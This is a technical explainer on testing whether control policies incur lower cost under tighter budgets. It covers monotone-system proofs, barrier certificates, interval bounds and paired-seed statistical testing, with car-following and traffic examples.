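The first term in each sum is the direct effect of a worse state, and the second is the effect of the policy's reaction. The reaction may cancel the direct effect but must not exceed it.

Suppose a car follows another vehicle, and $x$ is the number of metres by which the gap has shrunk below 30 metres. At each step the car closes in by $a$ metres, or drops back if $a$ is negative, and the vehicle ahead may brake and shrink the gap by a further $w$ metres:

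$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t+w_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{b}{10}-k\,x_t .$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly the car reacts to being close. The slope of the combined map is $1-k$, so the policy passes if $k\le 1$. Each metre of $x$ above 5 adds 1 to the cost. The table shows the car over two steps, starting from a gap of 30 metres. The vehicle ahead brakes during the second step, so $w=10$.

| Reaction $k$ | Slope $1-k$ | $x$ after each step, budget 20 | $x$ after each step, budget 40 | Cost, budget 20 | Cost, budget 40 |
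|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 13 | 4, 16 | 8 | 11 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 2, 11 | 4, 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 2, 9 | 4, 8 | 4 | 3 |

With $k=0.5$, the policy meets the condition and the costs are in order. With $k=2.5$, it fails the condition. The car on the looser budget gets closer in the first step, then drops back so hard that it has more room when the vehicle ahead brakes, so tightening the budget from 40 to 20 raises the cost from 3 to 4. With $k=1.5$, the policy also fails the condition, but the costs are still in order here, so failing it means only that the proof doesn't apply.

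The strongest reaction has the lowest cost at both budgets. Weakening the car's braking to get the guarantee would put the costs in the required order but make the car more dangerous at both budgets.

It is better to let the car react more often. If each step lasts $\tau$ seconds and the action is the speed at which the car closes in, the slope becomes $1-\tau k$. A policy with $k=2.5$ then passes if the car updates its action at least every 0.4 seconds. Alavi and colleagues use a condition of the same form for networks of oscillators that pull on one another. The step length times the strength of the pull must be at most 1, because a stronger pull could carry an oscillator past its neighbours in one step.

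In continuous time, a variable's effect on itself no longer matters. The derivative test of Angeli and Sontag requires only that no variable pushes another down and that no input pushes any variable down. But a car's braking fails this test too, because its closeness to the vehicle ahead and its speed are separate variables. Greater closeness makes the policy brake, which lowers the speed, and closeness has no direct effect on speed to offset even gentle braking. Measuring slowness instead of speed doesn't help, since greater slowness would then reduce closeness.

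*Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* explains that, as a general rule, positive feedback between monotone parts preserves monotonicity and negative feedback destroys it. Braking is negative feedback, so the order proof will seldom apply to driving. It suits tasks where a single quantity, such as a machine's temperature, describes the danger.

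### Barrier certificates for monotone systems

Alavi and colleagues used monotone dynamics to prove a different property, that a system never enters an unsafe state. Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that gives each state a number. In the simplest version, it has thresholds $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$ and meets three requirements:

- $B$ is at most $\gamma$ at every starting state.
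- $B$ is at least $\eta$ at every unsafe state.
- No step leads from a state where $B$ is at most $\delta$ to one where it is higher than $\delta$.

The system starts below the barrier and no single step can cross it, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

Alavi and colleagues assume that the unsafe set is upward-closed, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state gives another unsafe state. A limit on traffic density creates such a set. They prove that a monotone system with an upward-closed unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate. Any barrier certificate proves safety, so their new result is that every safe system of this kind has a monotone one.

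The construction collects every state the system can reach and every state below one of these. It sets $B=\gamma$ inside this collection and $B=\eta+1$ outside. This function is monotone because the collection contains everything below its members. The collection contains no unsafe state, since a reachable state above it would also be unsafe. No step leaves the collection, because if a state lies below a reachable state, its successor lies below the reachable state's successor, which is also reachable.

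Monotonicity also reduces the number of states to check. The method divides the state space into boxes, and every state in a box lies between its lowest corner, where every variable is at its minimum, and its highest corner, where every variable is at its maximum. If $B$ is low enough after a step from the highest corner, it is low enough after a step from anywhere in the box. For unsafe boxes, the method only needs to check that $B$ is high at the lowest corner. It can therefore ignore all the other corners, of which a box in 1,000 dimensions has $2^{1000} - 2$.

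Large boxes can fail this test even when the system is safe. In one example, a road has two segments, and either is unsafe if its density exceeds 40. At the highest corner of the safe box, both densities are 40. Traffic enters the first segment at a rate of 8.3 but can leave at only 4.9, so after a step of half a time unit its density is 41.7. Alavi and colleagues needed 103,000 boxes to certify this road with one-step checks, but only four with a 100-step version of the certificate. By the hundredth step, the density is safe again even if it started at the highest corner.

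They train a monotone network to serve as $B$, and a training loss of exactly zero means that it passes every check. Training may never reach zero, but it did on two large systems:

| System | Variables | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 seconds |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 seconds |

On both systems, one competing method failed to finish within 12 hours and the other ran out of memory. Two older monotone architectures also failed to certify the traffic system within 12 hours.

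These systems are easier to prove safe than their size suggests. Suppose the density is 10 in all 1,000 road segments and traffic enters at the highest permitted rate, 7.5. Each segment passes on traffic at a rate of 7.55, so the first density falls to 9.97 and the rest stay at 10. Since the system is monotone, densities that start at or below 10 never rise above 10. The actual starting densities are at most 5, so the traffic stays well below the unsafe level of 40. This proof takes a single simulator query. Alavi and colleagues' method finds its certificate without using the equations, but a search for a state from which no density rises could do the same.

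For the oscillators, the method also has to find a safe controller. In a monotone system, always applying the lowest input keeps every variable at or below the level any other controller would produce, so this controller is safe if any controller is.

Alavi and colleagues' certificates don't compare budgets. Two policies can both avoid the unsafe states while the one with the tighter budget incurs a higher cost. If a developer treated the budget as an input to the monotone system, a certificate for the loosest budget would cover every tighter one, but this again requires the no-overshoot condition. The controllers that Alavi and colleagues train are also non-decreasing in the state, so they can't reduce their input as the state gets worse.

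### Embedding other systems in monotone ones

Alavi and colleagues write that studying monotone systems "entails limited loss of generality", because a larger monotone system can contain any other system. The construction tracks a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $h$ on the state. It rewrites the next state as a function $g(x,z)$ that rises with $x$, falls as $z$ rises, and equals the true next state when $x=z$. The bounds then follow

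$$\ell_{t+1}=g(\ell_t,h_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=g(h_t,\ell_t).$$

The real state always stays between the lower and upper bounds. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) explains that every system has a decomposition function, which is used to turn a system with $n$ variables into one with $2n$. The bounds only approximate the set of reachable states, and they can be very loose.

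The car with $k=0.5$ shows how loose the bounds can be. Without random events, its next state is $x+b/10-0.5x$. If the bounds treat the car's current closeness and its braking separately, then $g(x,z)=x+b/10-0.5z$, and the distance between the bounds grows by half at each step, from two metres to 115 metres after ten steps. The real distance between two such cars halves at each step, so it shrinks from two metres to two millimetres over the same ten steps.

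*A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) makes the same criticism of methods that bound a neural controller's output without considering how that output depends on the state. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) reduces the problem by using the network's derivatives to capture how the controller and the system interact. In this example, combining the two terms into $0.5x$ before computing the bounds removes the error.

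Even perfect bounds wouldn't put two budgets in order, because the embedded system is monotone with respect to a different order, which *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) calls the southeast order. In this order, one pair of values is above another if its first value is at least as high and its second is at least as low. A real state $x$ corresponds to the pair $(x,x)$. The pair $(y,y)$ is above $(x,x)$ only if $y$ is both at least and at most $x$, so the southeast order never ranks two different real states.

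To compare budgets, the developer would have to show that the upper bound on cost at the tighter budget is below the lower bound at the looser one. This is possible only when the gap between the bounds at each budget is small compared with the difference in cost between the budgets. The embedding therefore extends safety proofs to more systems, but not the proof that tighter budgets give lower costs.

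### Testing with paired episodes

When no proof is available, the developer can estimate the difference in average cost by running paired episodes, one at each budget, with the same random seed. In simulation, the seed determines random events such as when a pedestrian steps out, so both cars face the same traffic and luck affects the comparison less. If all three conditions of the order proof hold, the episode with the tighter budget never has a higher cost than its pair. A single pair in which it does shows that at least one condition fails.

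Let $D$ be the cost at the tighter budget minus the cost at the looser one, and $\bar D$ its average over $n$ pairs. If episode costs range from 0 to 100, $D$ lies between −100 and 100. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the true mean is higher than the measured one by $t$ or more:

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[D]-\bar D\ge t\big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{200^2}\Big).$$

Suppose the measured difference is zero and the developer wants to rule out a mean reversal of 2 units with 95 percent confidence. Setting $t=2$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

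$$n=\frac{200^2\ln 20}{2\cdot 2^2}\approx 15{,}000\text{ pairs}.$$

If the measured cost were instead 3 units lower under the tighter budget, $t$ would be 5 and 2,400 pairs would be enough. Widely separated budgets are therefore easier to test than neighbouring ones.

Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of the benefit of pairing, because it uses only the range of $D$. With independent episodes, it requires only about 7,500 at each budget, half as many. Pairing saves episodes only if the analysis also uses the variance,

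$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 ,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of cost at the two budgets and $\rho$ is the correlation between costs in the same pair. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers combining paired episodes with empirical-Bernstein bounds, which use the variance measured in the test. One standard bound, with $V$ as the measured variance of $D$, holds with 95 percent confidence:

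$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le\bar D+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln 40}{n}}+\frac{7\cdot 200\,\ln 40}{3(n-1)} .$$

The table gives the number of pairs needed to rule out a reversal of 2 units when the measured difference is zero and each budget's costs have a standard deviation of about 28. The last column assumes that $\bar D$ is normally distributed.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of $D$ | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Bell curve |
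|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 15,000 | 4,500 | 1,080 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15,000 | 2,100 | 270 |
| 0.94 | 10 | 15,000 | 1,400 | 68 |

The figures based on a bell curve are risky to rely on when serious accidents are rare. A mean reversal of 2 units could come from one pair in 50 in which the tighter budget leads to an outcome 100 units worse. A test of 68 pairs has a 25 percent chance of including no such pair, and the measured variance would then not reflect these rare accidents.

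High correlations are possible in practice. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations for output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, wealth inequality fell clearly in the paired analysis, but the fall was indistinguishable from zero in an analysis that ignored the pairing.

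Pairing can also increase the variance. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports an inventory model in which shared random numbers had this effect because they made the costs of two policies negatively correlated. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain that the correlation is never negative if both systems are monotone in their random inputs as well as their states and cost rises with the state, because the same random numbers then push both costs in the same direction. A policy that overshoots can break this guarantee as well as the order of costs, so developers should measure the correlation in a small pilot test.

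Using the same seed doesn't ensure that both cars face the same events. A simulator usually takes random numbers from a single sequence. If one car brakes and the simulator uses an extra number to decide whether its tyres slip, the two runs use different numbers for every later event. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) solves this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "pedestrian 4 at second 12". The pedestrian then steps out at the same moment in both runs, whatever the cars did earlier.

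Sharing the environment's randomness between two runs doesn't remove the variation from a policy that picks its actions at random. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) separates these two sources of variation for language-model agents that use software tools. If the environment accounts for 40 percent of the variance in an agent's results, pairing runs this way lowers the variance of the difference between them by only 40 percent. For a driving policy, the developer can also use the same random number to select the action in both runs, with the actions ranked from most cautious to riskiest.

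Testing more budgets requires more episodes. A developer who tests 13 budgets has 12 neighbouring pairs to compare. By Hoeffding's inequality, being 95 percent confident about all 12 comparisons at once takes about 27,400 paired episodes for each, instead of the 15,000 needed for a single comparison. The result would cover only those 13 budgets and the starting situations in the test.
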